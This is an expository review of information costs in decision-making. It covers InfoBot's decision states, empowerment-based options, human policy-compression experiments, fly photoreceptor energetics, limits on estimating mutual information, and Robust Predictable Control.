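Genewein and colleagues suggest that hierarchies might also help when tasks change, because an agent could keep its general responses and relearn only the details. Their calculations assume fixed rewards, and they leave changing tasks to future work.

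## InfoBot: finding decision states in a trained agent

Van Dijk and colleagues computed goal information from tables with an entry for every combination of state, goal and action. Tables work for a building with a few hundred cells, but not for an agent that must find its way through buildings it has never seen. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, replaced the tables with neural networks. Their agent learns by trial and error to maximise

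average reward − (1/β) I(A;G|S),

so each nat about its goal that it uses to choose an action costs it 1/β units of reward. (Goyal and colleagues write β for the price itself.)

### A noisy channel for the goal

The agent's policy consists of two networks. The encoder takes the state s and the goal g, and outputs a random signal Z from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on both. The decoder takes the state and Z, and outputs a probability for each action. It never receives the goal, so any information about the goal that affects the action has to pass through Z. Information about the state doesn't count toward the number of bits the agent needs.

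If the encoder outputs the same distribution for every goal, Z is pure noise and the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal. Goyal and colleagues describe this shared behaviour as a default policy, or a set of habits. The default policy is the average of the agent's policies for its different goals, unlike the fixed defaults used in KL-regularised learning.

### A charge that a program can compute

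Calculating I(A;G|S) exactly would require computing the agent's action probabilities for every possible goal in every state it visits. Goyal and colleagues instead penalize a larger quantity that is easy to compute, which they derive in two steps.

In a given state, the goal affects Z and Z affects the action, so the data processing inequality gives

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S).

The right-hand side is the average of ln [p(z|s,g)/p(z|s)], where p(z|s) is the encoder's output averaged over all goals. This average is still hard to compute, so they replace it with a fixed distribution q(z), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The effect of the replacement is

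average of D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z)) = I(Z;G|S) + average of D(p(z|s)‖q(z)).

The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is at least I(Z;G|S), and therefore at least I(A;G|S). This variational bound holds for any q and becomes tighter as q approaches the true average. An agent that maximises reward minus this penalty therefore maximises a lower bound on the original objective.

The charge also has a simple formula. If Z is a single number with mean μ and variance σ², then

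D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z)) = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

In the earlier example, a corridor leads to a junction between two goals. In the corridor, the encoder can output a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both goals, so the charge is zero. At the junction, suppose it outputs a mean of −0.89 for the left-hand goal and +0.89 for the right-hand goal, with a variance of 0.2, and the decoder turns according to the sign of Z. The agent then turns toward its goal 97.7% of the time. Its action carries 0.84 bits about the goal, Z carries 0.91 bits, and the charge is 1.16 bits.

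The penalty is a sum over the states the agent visits, so each state contributes its own term, D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z)). Goyal and colleagues use this term as the state's score, and call a state a decision state if its score stays high despite the penalty. In the example, the junction is a decision state and the corridor isn't.

During training, the penalty on goal information pushes the encoder to pass on less about the goal in the current state. It also steers the agent away from routes where it would need more goal information later. Van Dijk and Polani's look-ahead method had a similar effect for information about the state.

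### From two rooms to ten

Goyal and colleagues first tested whether an agent trained this way does better in larger mazes without further training. In their MultiRoom task, a chain of rooms connects at random angles, and the agent has to get from the first room to a green square in the last. It sees only a 3 × 3 patch of cells, knows the direction and distance of the goal, and earns a reward only on arrival. After training in mazes with two rooms, the InfoBot agent solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms. An ordinary agent that received the goal directly solved fewer than half.

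In the FindObj task, the agent starts in the middle of nine rooms and looks for an object in one of the outer rooms. Agents trained in rooms of 3 × 3 cells had to search larger ones:

| Agent | Success in 5 × 5 rooms | Success in 8 × 8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal-directed agent | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot with no charge | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that the same two networks did worse than the ordinary agent when there was no penalty on the bits used, so the improvement came from the penalty, not the architecture. In MultiRoom the agent had learned to follow walls, and in FindObj it went straight from doorway to doorway. Both habits work for many goals and in buildings of any size. But Goyal and colleagues chose the size of the penalty separately for each task, by trying five values and reporting the one that gave the most improvement.

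The "goal" can be any extra input that an agent might do without. In one experiment it was a written instruction, such as to go to the northernmost tree. Penalizing the agent's use of the instruction raised its score on new maps from 0.57 to 0.89 for instructions about nearby landmarks, and from 0.59 to 0.81 for instructions that required comparing objects across the whole map, although the lower scores came from a different architecture. In another experiment the goal was a message from a second agent, and agents did better when their use of messages was penalized than when it was not. Atari games have no stated goal, so Goyal and colleagues used game states with a high estimated value instead. A high goal-information score is harder to interpret in these games, because the agent was never trying to reach the state it was given.

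### A reward for reaching decision states

The scores can also guide exploration. Junctions and doorways lead to new parts of a building, so an agent that seeks them out should find a distant goal sooner. Goyal and colleagues trained InfoBot in mazes with two rooms, froze the encoder and discarded the decoder. They then trained a new agent in larger mazes, with an extra reward in each state of

κ D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z)) / √c(s),

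where κ sets the size of the bonus and c(s) counts visits to the state. The old agent paid for goal information, and the new one earns a bonus for reaching places where the old one needed it. The bonus shrinks with repeated visits, so the agent doesn't stay at the first doorway it finds.

In mazes with three small rooms, the new InfoBot agent succeeded 90% of the time, and an agent with a plain visit-count bonus, κ/√c(s), succeeded 95% of the time. With five rooms, InfoBot's success rate fell to 85% and the visit-count agent's fell to 0%. The success rate of an agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards it for finding things it predicted badly, fell from 95% to 54%.

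These scores were soon out of date. Later in 2019, Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote their own version of InfoBot for *IR-VIC*, because the original code wasn't public, and trained every agent for about ten times as many steps. The table shows how often agents with different bonuses reached the goal.

| Bonus | Five small rooms, Goyal and colleagues | Five small rooms, Modhe and colleagues | Six large rooms, Modhe and colleagues |
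|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count alone | 0% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| InfoBot | 85% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| Encoder with random weights | not tested | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| IR-VIC | not tested | 99.4% | 92.9% |

The visit count's original 0% therefore probably reflects short training rather than an inability to solve the maze. The small rooms were also a poor test of decision states, since a bonus for corners and doorways there amounts to a bonus for visiting anything. The six larger rooms, up to 25 cells across, are a better test. InfoBot beat the visit count there by only about four percentage points, with standard errors of 1.2 and 2.2 points. This is modest evidence that knowing where the decision states are helps an agent explore.

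### Decision states without given goals

InfoBot needs a designer to supply goals and rewards, but Modhe and colleagues' own method, IR-VIC, does not. At the start of each journey, the program draws a random number Ω, which stands for an option. The agent's actions may depend on this number, and a separate network predicts it from the state where the journey ends. The agent scores higher when the prediction is good, so it learns to end up in a different place for each number. It maximises I(Ω;S_end), its empowerment, which is high if it can reliably reach many different states. As in InfoBot, the agent is also penalised for I(Ω;A|S), and its decision states are those where this quantity stays high.

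The two quantities are related. The last state depends on Ω only through the state and action just before it, so the data processing inequality and the chain rule give

I(Ω;S_end) ≤ I(Ω;S_last) + I(Ω;A_last|S_last),

where S_last and A_last are that state and action. Applying the same step to S_last, and so on back to the start, shows that empowerment is at most the sum of I(Ω;A|S) over the whole journey. An agent that can reliably reach four places, for example, must use at least 2 bits about its option along the way.

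So the penalty on option information can't be too high. At a weight of 1, each nat of option information subtracts 1 nat of empowerment, so the penalty is at least as large as the gain and the agent can do no better than ignore its option. Modhe and colleagues found that some agents learned no options at this weight, so every state scored zero. Training also failed at 0.1 in the larger mazes, and 0.01 worked best. Even then, they had to train the agent without a penalty at first and raise the weight gradually.

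Agents often learned only a few of the available options and used the rest interchangeably. So a map of decision states made this way depends on which options the agent happened to learn, much as InfoBot's map depends on the goals its designers chose.

### What a score can hide

The score can be higher than the amount of information the agent needs about its goal. At the junction, an encoder with means of −2 and +2 and a variance of 1 would produce the same behaviour as the one described above, but its score would be 2.89 bits instead of 1.16. Training should eventually remove this excess, but a map drawn before then may show where the encoder is inefficient instead of where the agent has to decide.

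Because the distribution q is fixed, the score can also be high when Z carries no information about the goal. If the encoder outputs a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 for every goal, for example, the score is again 2.89 bits. The training penalty discourages this in places where the agent trains, but not in a new building, where the frozen encoder may produce a high score simply because the view is unfamiliar.

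Giving the decoder memory can make a score too low. Once an agent has set off towards the north doorway, its recent path shows which doorway it needs. A decoder that remembers the path can keep the agent heading there without using Z, so the score falls even though the agent's actions still depend on its goal. Modhe and colleagues therefore gave their decoder only the current observation.

As with van Dijk and colleagues' subgoals, the decision states also depend on the set of goals. If every training goal lies to the left of a junction, the junction scores zero, and adding a single goal on the right would make it a decision state.

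Finally, a state can be critical for reward and still score zero. Suppose all the goals lie behind one locked door, and the only key is on a table near the entrance. An agent that walks past the key will fail, but because it should pick up the key whatever its goal is, it needs no goal information at the table. To find the states where mistakes lose the most reward, a designer needs a different measure, such as the difference in value between the best action and the others.

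### Does using less information help with new tasks?

InfoBot's results in larger mazes suggested that an agent generalises better if it depends less on the details of each task. Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2025) support a version of this idea in *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that compress what they observe and then face new tasks without further training. They derive a bound on the error in new tasks that depends on excess information, meaning whatever the compressed version keeps that doesn't help to predict the policy's actions. The bound gives a reason to remove this excess, but not to remove information that helps to predict the actions.

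Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, limited the information available to a human demonstrator instead of the agent. In two maze games, the demonstrator saw only the area around the player, so they had to explore. In a robot task, the demonstrator inserted a peg without seeing the shape of the hole. Policies trained on these demonstrations received the full images, and did better on new mazes and shapes than policies trained on demonstrations from fully informed people.

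Their theory explains this with a bound on the learner's loss of reward. One term grows with √(I/m), where I is the information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Other things being equal, 50 tasks at 1 bit each give the same value for this term as 200 tasks at 4 bits each. Another term grows if the demonstrator makes mistakes for lack of information, so a blindfold helps only if the demonstrator can still complete the task. The proof assumes a finite list of actions, which the maze games have but a robot arm generally doesn't.

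The method used to limit an agent's information also affects how well it performs. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two kinds of bottleneck on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. Letting the policy use only a small number of image features, selected according to the instruction, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. A KL penalty like InfoBot's lowered average success because it removed visual detail the policy needed, even though it preserved the information about which task to do. On the tasks where only the instruction specifies the goal, a network could still identify the task from the penalized policy's internal signals 99.9% of the time, but the robot succeeded only 33.6% of the time.

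An agent can also use too little information about its goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, study agents that learn from recordings of earlier behaviour. A common method is to pick a moment in a recording, treat some later state as the goal, and train the agent to take the action that the recording shows. If the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, each later state is a noisier clue to that action, so by the data processing inequality

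I(Aₜ;Sₜ₊ₖ|Sₜ) can only fall or stay the same as k grows.

Suppose a robot has to move three cubes in any order, and the recordings start with each cube equally often. A goal picture in which only one cube has moved shows which cube to pick up, which is 1.58 bits of information. A goal picture with all three cubes in their final places gives no information about which to pick up first.

Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at different distances, then tested all of them with a planner that supplied a series of nearby subgoals. Policies trained to imitate recordings of distant goals did much worse. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected, because they can also learn from differences in value between actions. In both cases, training on distant goals made the agent's actions less sensitive to small changes in the goal, even when the goal was close. Zhou and colleagues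 point out that this sensitivity isn't an estimate of I(A;G|S), but the result suggests that a map of decision states from such an agent could leave out junctions where the agent badly needs to consult its goal.

Their remedy is to train a teacher on nearby goals only. The main policy then learns to match both the teacher's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. This requires much more computation, but success at rearranging up to three cubes rose from 4% to 30%. When only one of the three cubes had to move, success rose from 18% to 74%.

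## People and animals: evidence that behaviour economises on information

The agents in the last section used less information because their designers penalised them for using more. People and animals may face a natural penalty, because nervous systems need energy to carry information and remembering what to do in each situation takes effort.

### The energy cost of a bit in a fly's eye

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured how much information single light-sensitive cells transmit in four fly species and estimated their energy use. They put an electrode into each cell and recorded its voltage while repeating the same randomly flickering light many times. They treated the average response as signal and the differences between repeats as noise, then used Shannon's formula for a noisy channel to calculate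 the cell's information rate in bits per second. They used the cell's voltage and electrical resistance to work out how fast it has to pump ions across its membrane, and how many molecules of ATP (the cell's fuel) the pumping takes.

In bright light, a cell of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits per second. The rate was 510 for a cell of its relative *D. virilis*, 955 for a blowfly cell and 1,130 for a flesh fly cell. The blowfly cell used about 7 billion ATP molecules per second, or roughly 7 million per bit.

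Within a single cell, each bit takes less energy as the light gets brighter. The cell uses about 20% of its maximum power even in complete darkness, and in dim light this fixed energy use is spread over only a few bits. Between species, however, faster cells use more energy per bit. The fastest cells transmit about five times as much information as the slowest but use about 25 times as much energy. Niven and colleagues estimate that energy use grows as the 1.7th power of a cell's highest information rate, so doubling the rate would take about 3.2 times the energy. They call the exponent preliminary because it is based on only four species. They conclude that evolution should remove capacity an animal doesn't need.

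These bits measure information about light, whether or not it affects what the fly does. A fly choosing between left and right uses at most 1 bit for that choice, while each of these cells sends hundreds of bits per second. Ignoring what it sees would save the fly no energy in its eye, because the cells would still respond to the light. The measurements offer a reason for animals to have modest senses, but they don't show how much energy policy information requires. Nor do they support the constant penalty per bit that the trade-off parameter β assumes.

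### How to place a person on the curve

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tests the idea that people give up some reward for policies that use less information about the state, which psychologists call policy compression. In a typical experiment, a person sees one picture (the state) at a time, presses one of several keys (the action), and learns from the rewards which key suits each picture.

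Researchers count how often the person pressed each key for each picture and estimate I(S;A) from these counts. They then plot the person's average reward against this estimate and compare the point with the optimal curve, which they compute from the true rewards using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Suppose three pictures appear equally often and each has its own correct key. A perfect score takes 1.58 bits. Someone who is right 80% of the time and splits the mistakes evenly between the two wrong keys uses 0.66 bits. This is the minimum for that score, so that person is on the curve. Someone else is also right 80% of the time, but their mistakes on a given picture are always the same wrong key, and that key is different for each picture. That person uses 0.86 bits, which would be enough to be right 86% of the time, so their score is six percentage points below the curve.

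Being on the curve doesn't show that a person is economising on information. An ordinary learning model, which presses each key with a probability proportional to exp[βQ(s,a)], also splits its mistakes evenly in this task, so it falls exactly on the curve even though it has no penalty for using information.

The two theories make different predictions when one key is useful more often than the others. The best policy under an information limit favours common actions, so a person choosing between two keys that are equally good for a picture should prefer the one they press more often for other pictures. This would explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier actions whether or not they are the most rewarding.

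The prediction that using less information makes choices more random holds if the overall mix of keys stays the same. It can fail if the mix changes, because a person who always presses one key uses no information and is perfectly predictable.

### Two hundred people and three keys

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online for three tasks, each with three pictures and three keys. Each task compared a control condition with one that should change how people compress their policies. The table shows the changes as Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation across people. The last column shows how strongly people preferred the common key over an equally good one or, for the time limit, how much more often they pressed it by mistake.

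| Change from the control condition | Policy information | Average reward | Preference for the common key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture appears three times as often as each of the others | No clear change | Up 0.34 | 0.25 and 0.15 for the two rarer pictures |
| One key is correct for all three pictures | Down 0.20 | Up 0.89 | 0.31 and 0.34 for the two pictures with another correct key |
| The time limit drops from 2 seconds to 1 | Down 0.50 | Down 0.49 | Up 0.32 for the picture with a different correct key |

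In the first task, the correct key for the frequent picture became the most common key. When people made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they pressed that key more often than the other wrong key, although both had the same chance of a reward. In the third task, two pictures shared a correct key, and time pressure made people press that key more often for the third picture. Time pressure didn't clearly increase the corresponding mistakes for the other two pictures.

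In the second task, anyone who pressed the shared key every time would earn the full reward with 0 bits of policy information. Policy information fell, but by so little compared with the variation between people that many of them evidently kept pressing different keys for no extra reward. Among people with low policy information, those who favoured the shared key more also tended to gain more reward from the change (r = 0.79).

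People who used more information in one task tended to use more in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. Lai and Gershman point out that this could reflect either a fixed capacity or how much effort each person chose to make.

### Why more bits should take more time

The theory assumes that the brain encodes the right response as a string of binary digits, with shorter strings for more common responses, and reads the digits at a constant rate. It therefore predicts that average reaction time rises in a straight line with policy information.

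In every condition of Lai and Gershman's tasks, people with higher policy information responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The ordinary learning model and a model that adds working memory both predicted the opposite. But these correlations compare different people, and a conscientious person might both respond slowly and learn the keys well. The time-pressure task is better evidence because the experimenters controlled the time, but many other theories also predict more mistakes under time pressure.

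If bits take time, the best number of bits depends on how long a person has to wait between choices. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, model people as maximising

average reward per trial / (reaction time + waiting time).

In their first experiment, 97 people pressed one of four keys for each of four pictures. The correct key earned a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose a response takes 0.4 seconds plus 0.3 seconds for each bit of information it uses about the picture. With no wait between trials, the best policy uses about 0.2 bits, because quick guesses leave time for more trials. With a wait of 2 seconds, it uses about 1.8 of the possible 2 bits.

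Liu and colleagues set the wait at 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds in different blocks. A second experiment, with 99 people, varied the number of pictures from two to six, and two more tested heavier memory loads and different sizes of reward. Across all four experiments, the model that best predicted people's policy information included a term for mental effort proportional to the square of that information. In such a model, going from 1 bit to 2 adds three times as much effort as going from 0 to 1.

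A quadratic cost does not change the optimal curve, because it is still best to earn any given reward with the fewest bits. But it means that a person's cost per bit can differ between tasks. Liu and colleagues registered their behavioural tests in advance but did the cost modelling afterwards, so the quadratic form needs a new test.

### A learning rule that charges for information

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from September, extend the reaction-time prediction to tasks with many steps. They start from SARSA, a standard learning algorithm whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. After each move, SARSA adjusts its estimate of the move's value towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next move. Wu and Sims subtract a charge for information from the reward:

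Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α { r − (1/β) ln [π(a|s)/p(a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) }.

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and p(a) is a running average of how often the agent takes each action. (Wu and Sims write β for the price itself.) They use the same comparison to predict how long the agent takes to respond in each state:

reaction time = T₀ + m D(π(a|s)‖p(a)),

where T₀ is the time needed for the movement and m is the extra time per unit of information. If an agent always goes right in some state but goes right in only a quarter of its moves overall, the divergence is 2 bits. The extra delay is twice as long as it would be if half of all its moves were to the right.

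Wu and Sims tested the algorithm, MI-SARSA, in two simulated grids. In one the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and in the other it walks along the edge of a cliff. A higher penalty on information reduced the agent's reward and shortened its predicted reaction times. Reaction times stayed long near the holes, near the goal and on the narrow path above the cliff, where mistakes lose a lot of reward. When the layout changed every 100 attempts, agents with a higher penalty lost less reward immediately after each change but did worse in the end.

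Wu and Sims set T₀ and m arbitrarily and did not fit the model to human data, so they did not measure how well it predicts real reaction times. The agent's slow responses near the cliff follow from the formula and the policy it learned.

An earlier result suggests that Wu and Sims's formula is incomplete. In some of Lai and Gershman's conditions, people's policy information rose as they learned while their reaction times kept falling. With a fixed m, Wu and Sims's formula predicts that reaction times would rise too. It also implies that an agent with no idea which key to press, and no favourite key, responds at top speed. Lai and Gershman's formula avoids this by adding a second term, the entropy of the current policy, so it predicts slower responses when people are undecided.

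There is also some evidence from animals for the charge itself. Lai and Gershman's learning model subtracts a similar charge from a reward before comparing the result with what the agent expected, and many neuroscientists think dopamine signals this kind of comparison. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* describes an experiment in which mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right. In some blocks, correct answers for one side earned twice as much water. Dopamine responses were weaker when policy complexity was higher, as one would expect if the brain subtracts such a charge.

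### Why people fall short of the curve

*The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021) compares 49 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder with 36 healthy people. Both groups had learned which of three keys was correct for each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. Average rewards followed the optimal curve closely, with correlations above 0.9 in both groups. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any learner who gets more answers right tends to move up the curve.

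Both groups earned less than the maximum possible with the policy information they used. The shortfall was larger for patients, for people with low policy information, and in blocks with more pictures. Patients used less information on average, but the results for both groups fell along the same curve, below the optimal one. Most of the 200 people in Lai and Gershman's study also earned less than the optimum.

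Gershman and Lai attribute the shortfall mainly to poor learning. They fitted a model with two parts, one that learns which keys to press and another that learns how much reward to expect. If the first part learns too fast relative to the second, the model settles on a policy that wastes information. The first part learned faster in the models fitted to patients. But the model learned more slowly overall than people did, and it didn't reproduce the growth in the shortfall as the number of pictures increased.

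A memory with a fixed number of slots might explain that larger shortfall. Suppose there are six pictures and three keys, and each key is correct for two pictures. Someone who remembers one picture for each key and guesses for the other three is right 67% of the time and uses 0.79 bits. If the same information were spread evenly over all six pictures, they would be right 84% of the time. With only three pictures, they would remember every key and have no shortfall.

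Part of the shortfall may also come from the way researchers estimate mutual information, which tends to come out too high in small samples. Suppose a person tosses a coin to choose between two keys and sees each of two pictures once. Half the time the two presses differ, and the table then shows a perfect link between picture and key, worth 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true figure is zero. With N trials the average error for a random chooser is roughly

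(number of states − 1) × (number of actions − 1) / 2N nats,

or 0.03 bits for three pictures, three keys and 90 trials.

Gershman and Lai used an estimator that averages over all the probability tables that could have produced a person's choices, giving more weight to tables with many entries near zero. This suits people who have learned the task but not people who choose at random. If someone pressed each of three keys exactly four times for each of six pictures, the estimator would give 0.09 bits instead of zero. An optimal policy with 0.09 bits is right about half the time, so this person, who is right a third of the time, would appear to fall far short of optimal. The error is much smaller for people who have learned most of the keys. It is largest for people with low policy information and in blocks with more pictures, where Gershman and Lai found the largest shortfalls.

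### Other explanations for simple behaviour

Slow learning can look like economising on information, because people who don't yet know which key is correct can't base their choices on the picture. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by having people practise before the analysed blocks. Slow learning also doesn't explain why people in Lai and Gershman's second task preferred one correct key to another that gave the same reward.

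That preference also counts against simple noise in choice, which would divide presses equally between the two keys. It counts against the working-memory model that Lai and Gershman tested, too, because that model learns the response to each picture separately and is unaffected by how common a key is as the response to other pictures.

Habit is harder to rule out. If pressing a key makes a person more likely to press it again, they will favour the common key in all three tasks, with or without a limit on information. Time pressure could also make people rely more on habit. Neither rival model in the comparison included a tendency to repeat common actions, so the results don't exclude a model that combines ordinary learning, limited memory and habit. Lai and Gershman accept that habits and other kinds of repetition may occur alongside the effects of limited capacity.

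Several versions of their theory fitted the choices and reaction times about equally well, so they chose one by comparing simulated learning curves with people's. In that version, people have a limited capacity and a level of reward they are content with. All of these analyses of human choices come from Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators, although other researchers collected the patient data.

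People don't always prefer the simpler policy. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that in some games without an explicit reward, players seek empowerment, which may lead them to more complex policies that give them more control over what happens.

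## Robots and deep networks: estimating the information a trained agent uses

In an experiment with three pictures and three keys, a psychologist can count how often a person pressed each key for each picture. Counting doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because the robot almost never receives the same image twice. The overestimate from small samples is largest when every image in a recording is different. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions then appears to use 1 bit per decision, although it uses no information from the images.

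The distribution of images is also unknown, and it depends on the agent. A driver who often overtakes other cars sees them close up more often than one who stays behind them, so I(S;A) averages over different scenes for each driver. An estimate from one agent's recordings may not hold for another agent, or for the same agent after more training.

Information is also hard to measure when actions are continuous. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that the mutual information between two continuous variables is the highest value obtainable by sorting both into bins. Suppose a deterministic network turns a camera image into a steering angle, and the angles are spread evenly over some range. With 10 equal bins, the image supplies 3.3 bits about the angle. With 1,000 bins it supplies 10 bits, and the number keeps growing as the bins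 get narrower, even if the network uses only the position of one white line.

Noise makes the figure finite. If the intended angles follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the steering adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the image supplies 3.3 bits. If the noise is 0.1 degrees, the image supplies 6.6 bits. The estimate depends on a noise level that the network's designer often chooses.

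### Estimates that are too high or too low

Researchers usually settle for upper or lower bounds on the information an agent uses. Suppose a network turns the state S into a noisy signal Z, and the agent chooses its action from Z alone. The variational upper bound, which InfoBot uses for goals, is too high unless its fixed reference distribution matches the overall distribution of Z.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses the leave-one-out bound for a robot's sensor. For each state in a batch, this bound uses the average distribution of Z over the other states as its reference, so it doesn't need a fixed one. This estimate is also too high on average. Both methods need a formula for the probability of Z in a given state, which a designer has for a network with added noise but usually not for a real camera.

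Contrastive estimators underestimate information. A network receives one signal and k states, and has to pick the state that produced the signal. Even if it never makes a mistake, this only shows that the signal can single out one state among k, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ k. With 128 states, the limit is 7 bits.

The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) trains a network to give each pair of state and signal a score f. The estimate, in nats, is

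average of f over real pairs − ln (average of exp[f] over shuffled pairs),

where a shuffled pair combines a signal with an unrelated state. If both averages are exact, the result can't exceed the true mutual information. With a limited sample, the second average can go badly wrong because a few rare pairs may dominate it. Suppose one shuffled pair in a million has a score of 20 and the rest score 0. The second term is then 6.2 nats, but a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly miss the rare one and give zero. The estimate would be 6.2 nats too high, although the method is supposed to give a lower limit.

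McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on artificial data for which they knew the true answer. They trained each estimator on batches of 128 samples. The table shows some of their results, converted into bits.

| True information | Contrastive | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own estimator. It fits one model that predicts X by itself and another that predicts X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average code length from the first's. The result can be too high or too low, because both code lengths are overestimates and their errors may not cancel. The estimator did very well here, but McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to come as close as possible to the known mutual information, which is impossible for a robot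 whose mutual information is unknown.

### What a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method takes N samples and reports a lower limit on the mutual information, and that this limit is correct at least 99% of the time whatever distribution the samples come from. Then, for N of at least 50, the number it reports is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits,

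with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true information is. From 1,000 samples, such a method can guarantee at most 27 bits, and from a million, 47. Doubling the sample adds only 2 bits. To guarantee 100 bits, one would need about 92 trillion samples.

The reason resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose someone draws 1,000 images at random and all of them are different. The source might be endless, but a source with only 50 million equally likely images would also give 1,000 different images 99% of the time. The smaller source has an entropy of 25.6 bits. A method that has to be right about both sources can't report more than 25.6 bits, because it can't tell them apart from the sample.

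Estimates from real text can exceed this limit. McAllester and Stratos used their difference of entropies to estimate the information shared by English sentences and their German translations, and got 55 bits per pair. They trained on about 160,000 pairs. A guaranteed lower limit from that many samples could not exceed 42 bits, and guaranteeing 55 bits would take at least 14 million pairs. When they shuffled the translations, so that the true figure should have been zero, their method gave −2.6 bits.

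The limit often doesn't matter for a single decision. An agent with four buttons can't use more than 2 bits per decision, however detailed its images are. The limit becomes a problem for long sequences of decisions, and for the signals inside a network, which may carry far more information than the action needs. It doesn't apply to upper bounds, which is one reason people who train agents prefer them.

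### Paying only for surprises

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, used an upper bound to train agents that need very few bits. Their example is a lane-keeping system, which may receive millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few about the car's position in its lane.

Their agent, RPC, consists of three main networks. An encoder φ turns the state into a noisy signal z, a policy chooses the action from z, and a model m predicts the next signal from the current signal and action. The agent's reward for each step is

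r − λ log₂ [φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) / m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ)],

where λ is the price of a bit. The designer sets a budget of bits, and the program raises λ when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent stays below.

InfoBot's penalty compares the signal with the same fixed distribution at every step. RPC's penalty compares it with the agent's own prediction, so it counts only what the agent failed to predict. Suppose the signal is a single number that tracks the distance to the car in front, and the encoder outputs a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is 3.3 bits against a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but only 0.03 bits against a prediction with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the car in front brakes hard and the encoder's mean is 0.5 instead of the predicted 1.9, RPC's penalty rises to 5.7 bits.

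An agent can therefore use fewer bits by learning to predict its signals better or by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues saw this avoidance in a simulated driving task, where the agent earned more reward for driving faster but lost reward if it crashed. Agents allowed fewer bits overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking, the agent used more bits per observation when it was within 15 metres of another car, and an agent with a tight limit on bits kept more than 30 metres away. A simulated walking robot needed the most bits when its foot touched the ground, so it learned to take longer steps.

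Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other methods on six control tasks, two of which used camera images. In the Walker task, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, each agent was limited to 0.3 bits per observation. RPC earned a total reward of 3,562. Two agents that compressed each observation separately earned about 530, and one with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, earned 1,978.

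Some of this difference comes from how each method counts information. All the agents had the same budget, but it applies to the charge, which is only an upper limit on the information used. An agent whose signals are compared with a fixed distribution is charged again at every step for things it could have predicted, so it may run out of budget while using less new information than RPC does. The results show that RPC performs better at a given charge, but not necessarily at a given amount of information.

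The charge is an upper limit on the directed information from states to signals. Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on the mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of signals, but that isn't quite right when actions affect later states. For example, if an agent ignores its sensor and acts on coin tosses, the charge can be zero even though the later states reveal every toss.

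If RPC predicts most of what it needs, it should still perform well when some observations are missing. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by deleting observations at random and letting the model fill in the missing signals. None of the agents had trained with missing observations. They all did about equally well with complete observations, but RPC kept more of its reward than the others when many were missing.

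They also proved a guarantee for an agent that gets no observations at all and relies entirely on its model. Its total reward is at most

R_max √(C/2)

below that of the same agent with observations, where R_max is the highest possible total and C is the charge for the whole task in nats. This only says something if C is less than 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the charge has to be below 0.02 nats per step. At 0.3 per step, C is about 30 and the formula allows a loss of nearly four times the maximum reward. The good results with missing observations are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

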